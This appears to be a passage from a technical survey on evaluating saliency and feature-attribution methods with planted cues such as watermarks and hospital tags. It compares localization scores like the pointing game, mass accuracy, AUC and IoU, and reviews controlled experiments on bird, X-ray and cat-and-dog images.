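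When $r = 1$, the labels are unchanged and the original features may suffice. A perfect network that did not use the watermark would still have $a(M) = 1$, and the formula would give the watermark half of the credit. Zhou and colleagues call this implication about $a(M)$ counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. If a tester defined $a(M)$ differently and found that the cue alone gave 80 per cent accuracy, the minimum share in the example above would drop from 0.78 to 0.61. The bound is therefore a consistency check for methods presented as following the Shapley axioms, and a map that falls below it may still describe the network correctly. At $r = 0.5$ the problem mostly disappears, because a network can't be accurate without using the cue.

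### The joint effective region

The tester also needs to know where in the image a correct attribution can fall, because it is not always on the watermark. Suppose every positive image has a watermark along the top edge and every negative image has one along the bottom. A network could use only the top edge, predicting "positive" if there is a watermark there and "negative" if there isn't. It would classify every image correctly without using the bottom edge. For a negative image, the correct map would highlight the empty strip at the top, and a tester who counted only the visible watermark would reject it.

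Zhou and colleagues therefore define the effective region of a manipulation as the set of pixels it changes, and score attributions against the joint effective region, the union of these regions over all the manipulations that could have been applied. In the example, the joint region consists of both strips, whichever one contains the watermark. If only positive images get a watermark, the region in a negative image is the place where the watermark would have been. In their bird experiments, the watermark was placed at random inside a rectangle, so the whole rectangle counts.

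Some of the circles drawn over *Where's Waldo?* scenes are filled and others are empty. A network can recognise an empty circle by the background visible inside it, so an answer key that covered only the outline would exclude the pixels that distinguish it from a filled circle.

The region has to include every pixel that changed, even slightly. If an experimenter re-saved only the watermarked images as JPEGs, compression would alter pixels throughout them, and a network could learn to detect the compression. The joint effective region would then be the entire image, making the test useless.

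Zhou and colleagues conclude that features outside the joint effective region cannot contribute to the network's high accuracy. This is too strong, because the suppressor variables discussed earlier could lie outside the region. For example, one of their manipulations darkens the centre of a photograph. A photograph taken at dusk is dark everywhere, so a network could detect the manipulation better by comparing the centre with the edges, which would then be suppressors. Label reassignment proves that the network uses information from inside the region, but it doesn't show whether the network also uses pixels outside the region to interpret that information.

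### Adding the cue to a trained model

Experimenters can also test reliance directly by adding the cue to new inputs and seeing how the predictions change. This works even when the original features also predict the label, so the experimenter can keep the original labels and study a model that has learned a realistic task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this test on a network that sorted hand X-rays into five age groups. They had pasted a hospital tag onto the training images from one group, children before puberty.

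Their measure is the spurious score. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the predicted class for an image without the cue $c$, let $x_{+c}$ be the same image with the cue added, and let $j$ be the class that went with the cue in training:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = \Pr\big[\hat y(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \ne j\big]$$

The score covers only images that the network would otherwise have put in another class. If the tag moves 900 out of 1,000 such images into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of their planted signals. They call it "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every class and for all three signals (the tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background).

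A high score shows that the cue is usually enough to change the prediction, but a tag could also change a prediction by covering a bone. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They argue that an earlier benchmark based on triggers (marks that an attacker plants to control a network's output) could not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change. Normal models can serve as a control. If the same tag in the same place rarely moves a normal model's predictions into the pre-puberty group, then the tag probably doesn't move the spurious model's predictions by covering part of the hand.

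A low score is harder to interpret, because it counts only changes in the predicted class. If the tag raised the probability of "pre-puberty" from 5 to 45 per cent on every image, but another class stayed at 50 per cent, the score would be zero. An attribution method that highlighted the tag would still be correct, since these methods explain a class's output value rather than which class is predicted. A score below the 0.1 threshold therefore doesn't prove that the tag has no effect on a normal model's output.

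Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this problem by measuring probabilities, and they remove the cue instead of adding it. They first check whether the model predicts the cue's label more often in texts where the cue points to the wrong label than in texts without the cue. A difference could still come from something else that tends to accompany the cue. For the cues that pass this check, a language model therefore rewrites each text to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, and the researchers test whether the probability of the cue's label falls. The word "never" shows why they need the second step. In their dataset, the odds ratio between "never" and the label "contradiction" is 2.86, but a sentence containing "never" often does contradict the sentence it is paired with.

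### Comparing two models

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, check that a model uses the planted signal by comparing it with a second model. They take texts from a real dataset, such as film reviews, insert an invented word that appears nowhere else in the data, and set the label according to that word. Adding these examples enlarges the original training data by 20 per cent. They train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data only, then test both on texts in which the inserted word alone determines the label.

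The model trained on the mixture should get close to 100 per cent, and the other model should be at chance. Both conditions were met in the reported experiments. The first result shows that the model has learned the rule and applies it to new texts. The second shows that a model that never learned the rule can't predict the test labels. If it could, something else in the texts must reveal them, and the first model might be using that instead.

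In effect, this is label reassignment with $r = 0.5$ applied to a sixth of the training data. The rest keeps its real labels, so the model also has to learn to recognize a good review. Bastings and colleagues confirm this by checking that both models perform about equally well on unmodified reviews. The resulting model resembles one that has picked up a shortcut in practice more closely than a network trained entirely on random labels does. The disadvantage is that the test proves reliance on the cue only for inputs that contain it.

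A stricter test uses reviews whose sentiment contradicts the label that the inserted word signals. If inserting one invented word makes the model call a glowing review negative, that word has overridden the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues found very similar results for attribution methods on these texts.

The control model in this design was trained on data without the inserted word. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues' *Feature salience* (2026) adds a control trained on data that contains the cue, but where the cue does not help predict the label. They put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs, and trained networks to tell the animals apart. For the control networks, they put the same watermark on half of the dog photographs and half of the cat photographs.

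The networks trained on images with the watermark unevenly split between cats and dogs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on similar test images. This fell to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. The controls scored 0.89 on both test sets, so the second set was not harder in itself. The fall shows that the networks trained on the uneven data had used the watermark to tell dogs from cats.

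### Partial and uneven reliance

Those networks still used the animals, however. A network that used only the watermark would have scored 0.5 on the balanced images, where the watermark carried no information. The networks relied on the watermark only partly, and there is no simple rule for how much of an attribution map it should then receive.

Some experimenters vary the strength of the cue and check whether the attributions change with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment that placed a coloured square in the corner of some dog pictures in a training set. As the share of dogs with a square rose, the network mistook more ships with a square for dogs and recognised fewer dogs without one. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses eleven shortcut rates from 0 to 100 per cent and an accuracy gap that widens as the classifier comes to prefer the shortcut. Such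 experiments can show that an attribution method ranks models in the right order, which is less demanding than getting the size of each attribution right.

Even with $r = 0.5$, a network with high accuracy may still respond to features other than the watermark. For example, it could give the correct class a probability of 0.99 for one watermarked bird and 0.7 for another because their plumage differs, and still classify both correctly. Zhou and colleagues argue that other features have little influence in networks with over 95 per cent accuracy, because they can account for only the few remaining errors. But these features can also change the probability without changing the predicted class. Accuracy does not measure that effect, and an attribution method may be correct to report it.

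Accuracy also doesn't show which part of the cue the network uses, a problem noted earlier with the digits of a timestamp. The watermark on the bird photographs combined the letters "IMG" with four random digits. The experimenter would have to print the letters and the digits separately on new images to find out which the network uses.

Finally, all these checks average over many inputs, while an attribution map describes one. If a model has a spurious score of 0.9, the tag doesn't change its prediction for one in ten of the images used to compute the score. The tag may also make little difference to the prediction for an X-ray whose bones already look like a young child's. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) documents a similar problem in language models asked to report which information influenced their answers. In 48 of 50 false reports, the model credited information but would have given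 the same answer without it.

To know the right answer for a single image, the tester has to measure how much the model relies on the planted signal for that image, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do in the removal test described earlier. This is easy with a planted watermark, because the tester still has the original photograph to compare with the watermarked one. If an image never had a watermark, the equivalent test is to add one.

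## Scoring an attribution against a known region

After showing that the network uses the timestamp and marking where a correct attribution can fall, a tester scores the attribution map against that region. Researchers use about a dozen scores for this, and the same map can do well on one and badly on another. Below, $G$ is the ground-truth region, $|G|$ is the number of pixels in it, $N$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. Most of the scores require attributions that are zero or positive.

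### What each score rewards

The pointing game uses only the highest pixel on the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced it, counts a hit if that pixel lies on the object and a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits:

$$\text{pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Nothing else on the map affects the result.

Another group of scores measures how much of the total attribution falls inside the region:

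$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}$$

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced this ratio as the energy-based pointing game, with a box around an object as the region. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call it relevance mass accuracy and use the object's exact outline. The attribution percentage of Zhou and colleagues is the same ratio with $|s_i|$ in place of $s_i$. A map scores well on any of these if its attribution falls inside the region, even if it covers very little of the region. A map with a single non-zero pixel inside the region gets the maximum score of 1. Dividing the ratio by the region's share of the image, $|G|/N$, gives the enrichment, which is how many times as much attribution the region gets as it would from an even spread.

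Ranking scores ignore the size of the attributions and keep only their order. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest pixels that lie in $G$, and recall is the share of $G$ that those $k$ pixels cover. Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, sets $k = |G|$, at which point precision and recall are equal. The mean rank $\bar r$ is the average position of the region's pixels when all pixels are sorted from highest to lowest. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random pixel from the region scores higher than a random pixel from outside it, with ties counting half. It follows directly from the mean rank:

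$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\bar r - (|G|+1)/2}{N - |G|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two shapes. The tester picks a threshold, keeps the set $B$ of pixels above it, and computes

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}$$

IoU is high only if the highlighted area fills the region and stops at its edge.

The remaining scores treat the map and the region as two distributions. Let $p_i$ be the map divided by its total, and let $q_i$ be $1/|G|$ inside the region and zero outside. Researchers who predict where people look in a picture compare such distributions with the similarity score and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

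$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i \in G} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Both favour a map that spreads its attribution evenly over the whole region. KL is zero for a perfect match and infinite if any pixel in the region has zero attribution, so testers usually add a small constant to the map. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels:

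$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j f_{ij} = p_i,\; \sum_i f_{ij} = q_j$$

The earth mover's distance is the only score here that distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. If all the attribution falls one pixel to the left of the timestamp, the mass inside the timestamp is zero, the same as if it all fell in the opposite corner, but the earth mover's distance is much smaller.

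### One map under several scores

In this example, an image of 100 pixels has a known region of 10 pixels, and the attributions in its map add up to 100. The highest-scoring pixel lies outside the region and scores 10. Inside the region, five pixels score 7 each and the other five score 1 each. Outside it, four more pixels score 4 each and the remaining 85 score 0.4 each.

| Score | This map | Chance | Best possible |
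|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit 10% of the time | hit |
| Mass accuracy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Enrichment | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Precision at 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Rank accuracy (precision at 10) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| IoU of the top ten pixels | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 8.5 | 50.5 | 5.5 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Similarity | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 1.33 | 2.30 | 0 |

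The chance column assumes an even map for mass, enrichment, similarity and KL, and a random pixel order for the rest. The earth mover's distance is missing because it depends on where the pixels are.

The map fails the pointing game but has a nearly perfect AUC. The AUC is high because the 85 faint pixels all rank below every pixel in the region, and AUC doesn't depend on how faint they are. Together they make up 34 per cent of the total attribution, which lowers the mass score. This gap is common when the region is small, because most of the image is then easy to rank correctly.

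Published results contain similar disagreements. *G-CAME* (2023), which proposes an attribution method for object detectors, reports that an earlier method, D-RISE, put its peak inside the correct box 86 per cent of the time but only 18.4 per cent of its mass there. The paper that introduced the pointing game also proposed an attribution method with two versions. The contrastive version, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, had the best pointing accuracy on every network. But when the researchers drew boxes from the maps and required an IoU of at least 0.5, the contrastive version was wrong for 57.0 per cent of images, compared with 38.7 per cent for the plain version. The contrastive maps usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but gives a box that doesn't match the object.

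### Choices that change the ranking

**Thresholds.** IoU depends on which pixels the tester keeps. For the map above, it is 0.33 with the top ten pixels, 0.45 with every pixel that reaches half the maximum, and 0.67 with every pixel that reaches a tenth of it. No single threshold suits every method. In the box test just described, the researchers set the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean and tuned the multiple for each method. The best value was 5 for the plain gradient, 1 for LRP and 0 for the contrastive maps. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) is more open about the problem because it reports accuracy at a range of thresholds. It uses an extended pointing game from earlier work, which counts all points above a threshold.

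The score depends on how the tester handles negative attributions. In the earlier example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, integrated gradients gave $-2$ to $X_1$ and $3$ to the suppressor $X_2$. Suppose the answer key contains only $X_1$. If the tester takes absolute values, $X_1$ gets 2/5 of the attribution, or 0.40. If the tester drops negative values, $X_1$ gets 0. Dividing the signed value by the signed total of $1$ gives $-2$, which can't be interpreted as a share.

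The choice between signed and absolute scores also affects retraining tests. Remove-and-retrain normally deletes the features with the highest signed scores, so features with large negative scores stay in the data and the new network can learn from them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) ranks features by absolute value instead. In its example with integrated gradients, deleting 90 per cent of the features in that order lowered accuracy to 6 per cent below the level reached with random deletion. Under the original test, many popular methods had performed no better than random.

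Squaring every attribution in the worked example leaves their order unchanged but raises the mass accuracy from 0.40 to 0.58. A colour image has three attributions per pixel, and Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them into one. Adding the squares worked best for mass accuracy, while taking the largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy. They reported each method's best result, so their scores are what a method can achieve after tuning against the known region. An engineer who doesn't know the cue can't tune a method this way.

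*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map to the range 0 to 1 before measuring the fraction of its mass inside the region. This doesn't change the result if the map's lowest value is already zero, as it usually is for Grad-CAM, but it can badly distort the result for a signed map. If ten pixels in the region score 1, one pixel outside scores $-1$ and the other 89 score 0, the fraction is 0.91 with absolute values but 0.18 after rescaling, because each zero becomes 0.5.

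**Smoothing and coarse maps.** Suppose the region in the worked example is a block of two rows by five in the middle of the image, with the 7s in one row and the 1s in the other, and the brighter pixels outside it are isolated. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours moves the peak into the region, so the pointing game result changes from a miss to a hit. The blur also spreads attribution across the region's edges, which lowers the mass accuracy from 0.40 to about 0.25.

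"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop", which introduced the pointing game, blurred the noisy maps of three rival methods, which helped those methods slightly. It also widened every object by 15 pixels on every side, to be fair to a method whose maps were only 7 cells across. That margin is reasonable for a large object in a photograph, but it would enlarge a timestamp of 20 by 60 pixels to 50 by 90, nearly four times its area.

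A coarse map cannot get a perfect score on a small cue, even when it is as accurate as its grid allows. If Grad-CAM has a 14 by 14 grid and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A timestamp 8 pixels high and 32 wide fills, at best, half of each of two cells, so a map that highlights exactly those two cells has a mass accuracy of 0.50. The usual smooth upsampling would lower it further.

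**Size of the region.** Arras and colleagues asked a network questions about objects in computer-drawn scenes and measured how well each method found the object. Over all objects, Grad-CAM had the lowest mean rank accuracy of any method, 0.17. Its median was 0.01, so on half the images it found practically none of the object. On large objects its mean was 0.55, level with the plain gradient and slightly ahead of gradient times input. LRP's mean hardly changed, from 0.72 over all objects to 0.73 on large ones. Benchmarks with small and large watermarks could therefore rank the same methods differently.

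The known region can be larger than the part the model uses. Suppose a network uses only three of the ten pixels in the region, like the network that reads only the first digit of a timestamp, and a perfect map divides its attribution equally among those three. The map has a mass accuracy of 1 and scores a hit in the pointing game, but its IoU and similarity are both 0.30, its AUC is 0.65 and its KL is infinite. Arras and colleagues reject IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, though a classifier may need only part of it.

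Mass accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can't distinguish this perfect map from one spread evenly over all ten pixels. When Arras and colleagues counted only the object in question as correct, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.85 and integrated gradients 0.71. When they counted every object in the scene, the scores for the same maps were 0.96 and 0.97. The wider region hid that integrated gradients put about a quarter of its attribution on other objects. In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) found a related error using networks whose workings they had designed themselves. Methods highlighted every instance of a concept when only some of them contributed to the output. If the region included every instance, this error would not lower the score.

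For a planted cue, mass accuracy is usually safer than IoU, because the tester rarely knows which part of the cue the network uses. IoU makes sense only after a further test shows that the network needs the whole region.

### Chance levels and controls

A mass accuracy of 0.40 is four times chance if the region covers 10 per cent of the image, but equal to chance if it covers 40 per cent. Zhou and colleagues therefore plot the attribution percentage against the region's share of the image, so that random maps fall on the diagonal. In one of their text experiments, the words that determined the label made up 7.9 per cent of the text and got 8.6 per cent of a network's attention weights, so the enrichment, the ratio of the two, was only about 1.1. Enrichment needs care when regions differ in size, because it cannot exceed $N/|G|$, which is 2.5 for a region that covers 40 per cent of the image.

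Many comparisons of methods do not report the average size of the regions they score against. *IS-CAM* (2020) compares six relatives of Grad-CAM on 2,000 photographs and finds that, on the VGG-16 network, they place between 42.5 and 43.2 per cent of their attribution mass in the object's box. Readers cannot tell whether 43 per cent is good without knowing the average box size. The results are also weak evidence for any ranking, because the gaps are less than one percentage point and a different method comes first on the two other networks.

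A uniform or random map is also too easy a baseline to beat. Photographers put their subject in the middle, so in the first pointing-game experiments a rule that always pointed at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent on one photograph collection, while LRP scored 68.1 per cent with one of the networks. On a second collection with more crowded scenes, the centre rule's score fell to 27.7 per cent. A timestamp that is always in the top-left corner is a worse case, because a fixed map of that corner would get a perfect score without using the network. Varying the cue's position helps, as long as the answer key still includes the places where the cue could have been.

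Planted cues also tend to stand out. A Laplace filter, which is a standard edge detector, compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

$$L_{r,c} = x_{r+1,c} + x_{r-1,c} + x_{r,c+1} + x_{r,c-1} - 4x_{r,c}$$

One control is to score a Laplace filter, which uses no information about the network, in place of the attribution method. The filter produces large values where white letters sit on the dark corner of an X-ray, so it would score well on mass accuracy and on the pointing game. An attribution method's score is evidence about the network only if it beats the filter's. A second control applies the same attribution method to a network trained on data in which the cue is unrelated to the label. If the score stays as high, the method is responding to the cue's appearance. Clark and colleagues used both controls in 2026 and found that the watermark stood out in the maps whether or not it was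 informative, and that the maps resembled the output of a Laplace filter.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Researchers disagree about what these scores measure. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity to the model. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use both to measure alignment with annotations, most of them made by people, and test faithfulness separately. The formulas are the same for either purpose. According to an online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, the scores test fidelity if the region was fixed by the way the data were generated, and plausibility if people drew it. The catalogue also notes that both kinds of comparison assume that a model with correct predictions used the intended features, which is why the reliance checks have to come first.

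A rise in a localization score can also mislead when the network itself has changed. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) compares two models, one of which had extra training aimed at its attribution maps. Pointing accuracy and mass accuracy went up, but three tests that insert or remove the highest-scoring parts of the image gave conflicting results on which model was better. Those tests have the faults described earlier, so they don't prove that the gain was false. Still, the higher localization scores alone don't show that the model relied more on the marked region after the extra training.

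Some studies test the metrics themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrows two ideas from psychological test design. Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image. Internal consistency is high if different metrics, applied to the same maps, order the images in the same way. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies a check from earlier work that ranks the attribution methods separately on each image and measures how well the rankings agree. It describes reliability as necessary for validity.

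Reliability isn't sufficient, though. Every method in the CLEVR-XAI experiments had a higher mean mass accuracy on large objects than on all objects together. If object sizes vary widely, inter-method reliability could therefore be high simply because all the scores depend on the size of the region. A consistent ranking of methods across images is more informative, since the methods are compared on the same region within each image, but a method that merely detects edges could still rank consistently high.

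Reviews suggest that reporting habits make this worse. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reduced the more than 400 metrics it counted to 41 distinct kinds, and many of the originals differed only in settings or datasets. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found that researchers often introduce metrics without stating which property they target, seldom test how sensitive a new metric is to its settings, and rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces conflicting results across studies partly to inconsistent masking thresholds and baselines. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) proposes treating the metric, the form of the region and the threshold as variables to study together.

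Knowing the correct region removes doubt about what an attribution should highlight, but the results may not hold for more complex models and datasets. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* describes a first attempt to build images with ground-truth maps, using rules from tests of human visual reasoning. The attempt produced such maps only for very simple models, and the results did not match later ones from more complex models and datasets.

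## Marks and artifacts added to photographs and medical scans

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first controlled tests of saliency maps in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers and printed a one-word caption at the bottom of each. They then trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. At a noise level of 0, every taxi had the caption "cab". At 0.3, a random word replaced the correct one in 30 per cent of the pictures.

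Testing each network on pictures without captions showed which cue it used. Accuracy on taxis stayed high at every noise level, so even the network trained with perfectly reliable captions had learned to recognise a taxi. On cucumbers, accuracy was lower for the networks trained with more reliable captions.

Fifty people recruited online then looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps for the two networks with the extreme noise levels, 0 and 1. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to each network. They rated the more important one higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For taxis, they thought the caption mattered more to the network trained on reliable captions, although that network did not need it.

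This result could mean that the maps were wrong or that people misread correct maps. The ground truth is also approximate, because a network that does well without captions can use the picture but may still use a caption when there is one. Showing the network a taxi with the caption "cucumber" would have been a better test.

### Five artifacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning labels at random and computing a score instead of asking people. They trained a network on a standard bird dataset, picked the four pairs of species it confused most, and gathered 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. They then trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch. Each network learned to distinguish one pair of similar species, with one of five artifacts added only to images in the positive class.

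| Artifact | Change to the photograph | Strengths in the visibility test |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Blurs everything outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Brightness | Darkens a central circle, most strongly in the middle | 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hue | Shifts the colours in a vertical stripe | 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Noise | Gives random colours to some pixels in a vertical stripe | 2 to 10 per cent of pixels |
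| Watermark | Prints "IMG" and four digits somewhere in a rectangle | Text 7 to 15 pixels high |

When the labels were random, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the joint effective region. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in the region when the region covered 40 per cent of the image, a ratio of only 1.7. SHAP's performance also depended heavily on the type of artifact.

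A score of 100 per cent is a strict target because the attribution percentage uses absolute values, so random errors in the scores of irrelevant pixels add up instead of cancelling as they would in a signed sum. But these errors would explain the whole gap only if they averaged 30 per cent of the typical score inside the region. Some of the attribution outside the region may also be correct, if the network used those pixels as suppressors.

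The methods often found a watermark more easily in images that had one than in images where its absence was the clue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and predicts "negative" by default when it detects none. LIME greys out patches of an image, which can hide a watermark but can't create one. A map for a negative prediction may therefore mislead an engineer about why the network made that prediction.

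Another test tracked the attribution percentage during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be making more use of the artifact, so the percentage should rise too. It rose reliably only for SHAP on watermarks, and the trend for other combinations was weak or noisy. Failing this test is arguably more damaging than missing the 100 per cent target, because a method could pass it even with a constant amount of error in its maps.

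To test whether an artifact's visibility affects attribution, Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 networks in groups of five, with the same artifact in the same region at different strengths within each group. They argue that visibility should not matter as long as the network uses the artifact. SHAP on watermarks, the most successful combination in the study, gave more attribution to larger watermarks, so it worked best on the marks an engineer would be most likely to notice without help. No other combination of method and artifact showed a consistent trend.

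The last test varied $r$, the probability that an image keeps its original label, from 0.5 to 1 across 120 networks. For a nearly perfect network, the Shapley argument described earlier gives the artifact a minimum share of $1.5 - r$, which falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose. The gradient also followed the predicted range, but only in images that had the watermark. For the other artifacts, even SHAP, which is meant to estimate Shapley values, showed no such trend. This is the weakest of the four tests, because the predicted range depends on a debatable definition of what the network could do with the artifact alone. The range also comes from dividing up accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides up the output for one image.

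Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone relies on a saliency map. In it, an engineer trains a network that has to use a known artifact and checks whether the method highlights it. Since the results differed so much between artifacts, success with a watermark is weak evidence that the method would reveal a blur.

### A watermark with and without information

An attribution method might pass a watermark test by highlighting a conspicuous mark that the network ignores. Clark and colleagues tested for this by showing the same watermarked photographs to three groups of networks. The first group was trained on the uneven data described earlier, in which the watermark was more common on dogs than on cats. The second was trained on the balanced data, in which it was equally common on both, and the third on photographs without watermarks.

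The watermark was a light, translucent logo with text, in a fixed place near the top of the image. It covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels (12 per cent). The dataset had 9,600 photographs. Each group had 25 small convolutional networks, trained on five splits of the data with five random starts for each split. The table gives each group's average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

| Training data | Uneven test set | Balanced test set | Unmarked test set |
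|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Unmarked | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on uneven data relied only partly on the watermark. A classifier using only the watermark would reach an AUC of 0.80 on the uneven test set, and one using only the animals could reach almost 0.90, so even a perfect attribution method might assign much of the credit to the animal.

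Clark and colleagues made two versions of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to both. Deconvolution is an older relative of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator of the basic LRP rule, while LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The score was the enrichment of the watermarked area, calculated from absolute values. These are the averages for cats with the watermark:

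| Method | Uneven training | Balanced training | Unmarked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The scores in the first column are only slightly higher than those in the second, and those in the third are the highest. If attribution mainly reflected how informative the watermark was, the first column should be far above the other two. A Laplace edge filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79. Without the watermark, the same area of the photographs scored between 0.97 and 1.24 for all five methods. Results were similar for dogs and for watermarks in random positions.

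Clark and colleagues summarise this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in enrichment that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent, depending on the method, while training on uneven rather than balanced data explained 2 or 3 per cent. They conclude that the attributions depend mainly on the watermark's visual salience and only slightly on what the network has learned. They suggest that earlier successes should be re-examined, including the well-known discovery of a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

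### How far salience explains the result

The figure of 2 or 3 per cent leaves out the networks that were trained on images without watermarks. With all three groups included, training explained between 8 and 31 per cent of the variation.

The figure is also low because the calculation pools photographs with and without the watermark. Training makes little difference to the unmarked photographs, and the large gap between the two kinds counts as variation that training does not explain. For watermarked photographs alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the choice between uneven and balanced data explains roughly 9 to 19 per cent of the variation, several times the headline figure. The highest value is for LRP-αβ.

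Some of the high scores for the networks trained without watermarks may also be justified. Their AUC fell from 0.898 on unmarked photographs to 0.871 on the balanced test set, so the watermark must have changed their outputs. It fell further, to 0.847, on the uneven test set, where most of the watermarked animals are dogs. A watermark that pushed outputs towards "dog" would have raised the AUC there, so the watermark probably pushed them towards "cat" on average. Attribution to the watermark is therefore at least partly correct by the model-reliance standard, although it is an error by the data-generating standard because these networks never learned any link between the watermark and the label.

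For the networks trained on balanced data, AUC hardly differed between the three test sets, so the watermark had little effect on how they ranked the animals. Yet most methods gave the watermark about 1.7 times the average attribution. One possible reason is that the networks used parts of the translucent watermark as suppressors. Pixels under the watermark also still show some of the photograph, so part of their attribution may belong to the animal.

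Taking absolute values may be another reason. Suppose the pixels on one side of a letter each raise the score for "dog" by 1, and the same number on the other side each lower it by 1. The letter as a whole has no effect on the output, and the signed attributions correctly add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to a large number. Clark and colleagues reasonably wanted a measure of importance that did not depend on the class, but absolute values hide the difference between a watermark that changes the prediction and one whose effects cancel.

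The study would be more conclusive if it compared the attributions with the change in each network's output when the watermark is added. The pairs of photographs needed for this already exist. The current results are strong evidence that attributions can highlight a watermark even when it is not informative about the label, but weaker evidence about whether attributions follow the network's reliance on the watermark. No published reply to the study was known as of December 2026.

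### Bright pixels and black baselines

Another experiment by Clark and colleagues exposed a fault that does not depend on the choice of standard. They reversed the pixel coding, so that 0 was the lightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. The photographs looked the same to a person, and the networks performed as before. Those trained on uneven data still relied on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.922 on uneven test images to 0.782 on balanced ones.

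The attributions changed greatly. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave less attribution to the watermarked area than to the same area without the watermark, for all three groups of networks. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained on uneven or balanced data. Simply because of how a file stored white, an engineer using these methods could have missed a watermark that the network depended on.

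Most of this is the problem of the black ball on a white background, described earlier, which affects any method that multiplies by the pixel's value. The reversal changes a light pixel's value from 0.9 to 0.1, so its multiplier is nine times smaller. A different baseline would change which colours disappear, but Clark and colleagues used the default settings, as many engineers would.

Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still favoured the watermark after the reversal. Since reversing the coding doesn't change the absolute output of the Laplace filter, these two methods may be responding to edges. The other three seem to depend more on pixel values, so they resembled an edge filter in the main experiment partly because of the coding used there.

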